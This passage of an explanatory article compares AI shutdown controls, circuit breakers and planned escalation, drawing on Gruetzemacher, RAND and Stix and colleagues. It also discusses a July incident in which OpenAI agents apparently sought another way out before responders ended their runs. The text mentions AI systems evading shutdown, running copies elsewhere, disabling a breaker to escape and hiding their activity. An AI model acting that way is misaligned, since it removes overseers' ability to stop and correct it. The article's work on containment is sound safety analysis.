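The evidence that shutdown controls work comes mainly from other industries, such as nuclear power, where reactors are designed to shut down automatically if they lose power. Nobody has shown that these controls would contain a highly capable AI system trying to evade them. They also affect only the equipment they are attached to, so cutting the power to one building won't stop a copy running in another.

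### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher also argues that accidental and adversarial losses of control need different responses. In an accidental one, AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to contain it.

| | Circuit breaker | Planned escalation |
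|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
| How it starts | Automatically, at a limit set in advance | People authorize each step |
| How it ends | Quick reset after an investigation | People verify that they have removed the threat |
| Example | A halt in stock trading | Isolating one system, then disconnecting networks, then cutting power |

Stock exchanges and nuclear plants already use circuit breakers, which is good evidence that automatic stops can work. Gruetzemacher's division between the two responses is an untested framework for catastrophes, and he does not explain how to detect and verify a loss of control. Operators may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing.

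The July incident was much smaller than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher has in mind, but it shows why the distinction matters. OpenAI's quick repair and restart would have been reasonable after an accident, but not when the agents were looking for another way out.

Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself is compromised. This stops an agent from escaping by disabling the breaker, but it also lets a saboteur cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker. A shutdown may be acceptable for a coding agent, but an agent that helps run a hospital or power grid should switch to a reduced mode instead.

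### Faster or stronger?

Another reply is that most AI incidents so far have needed a quicker stop, not a more powerful one. Michael Vermeer of RAND made a similar point to Hall when he said that local action could have been enough. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain, and distinguishes them from losses of control that are very costly to contain or permanent.

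The July incident supports this view. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the agents resisted when responders ended their runs. The delays came before anyone ordered a stop, so a stronger stop command would not have shortened them, but an automatic pause might have.

This reply has more direct evidence from AI than the other two, but it comes from a few incidents that companies noticed and disclosed. It would not include cases where an AI system successfully hid its activity. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to give more capable systems wider permissions and more sensitive work, which could make future incidents harder to contain. But they expect ordinary malfunctions to continue even if researchers learn to make AI systems share human goals, so being able to stop a system quickly would still be useful.
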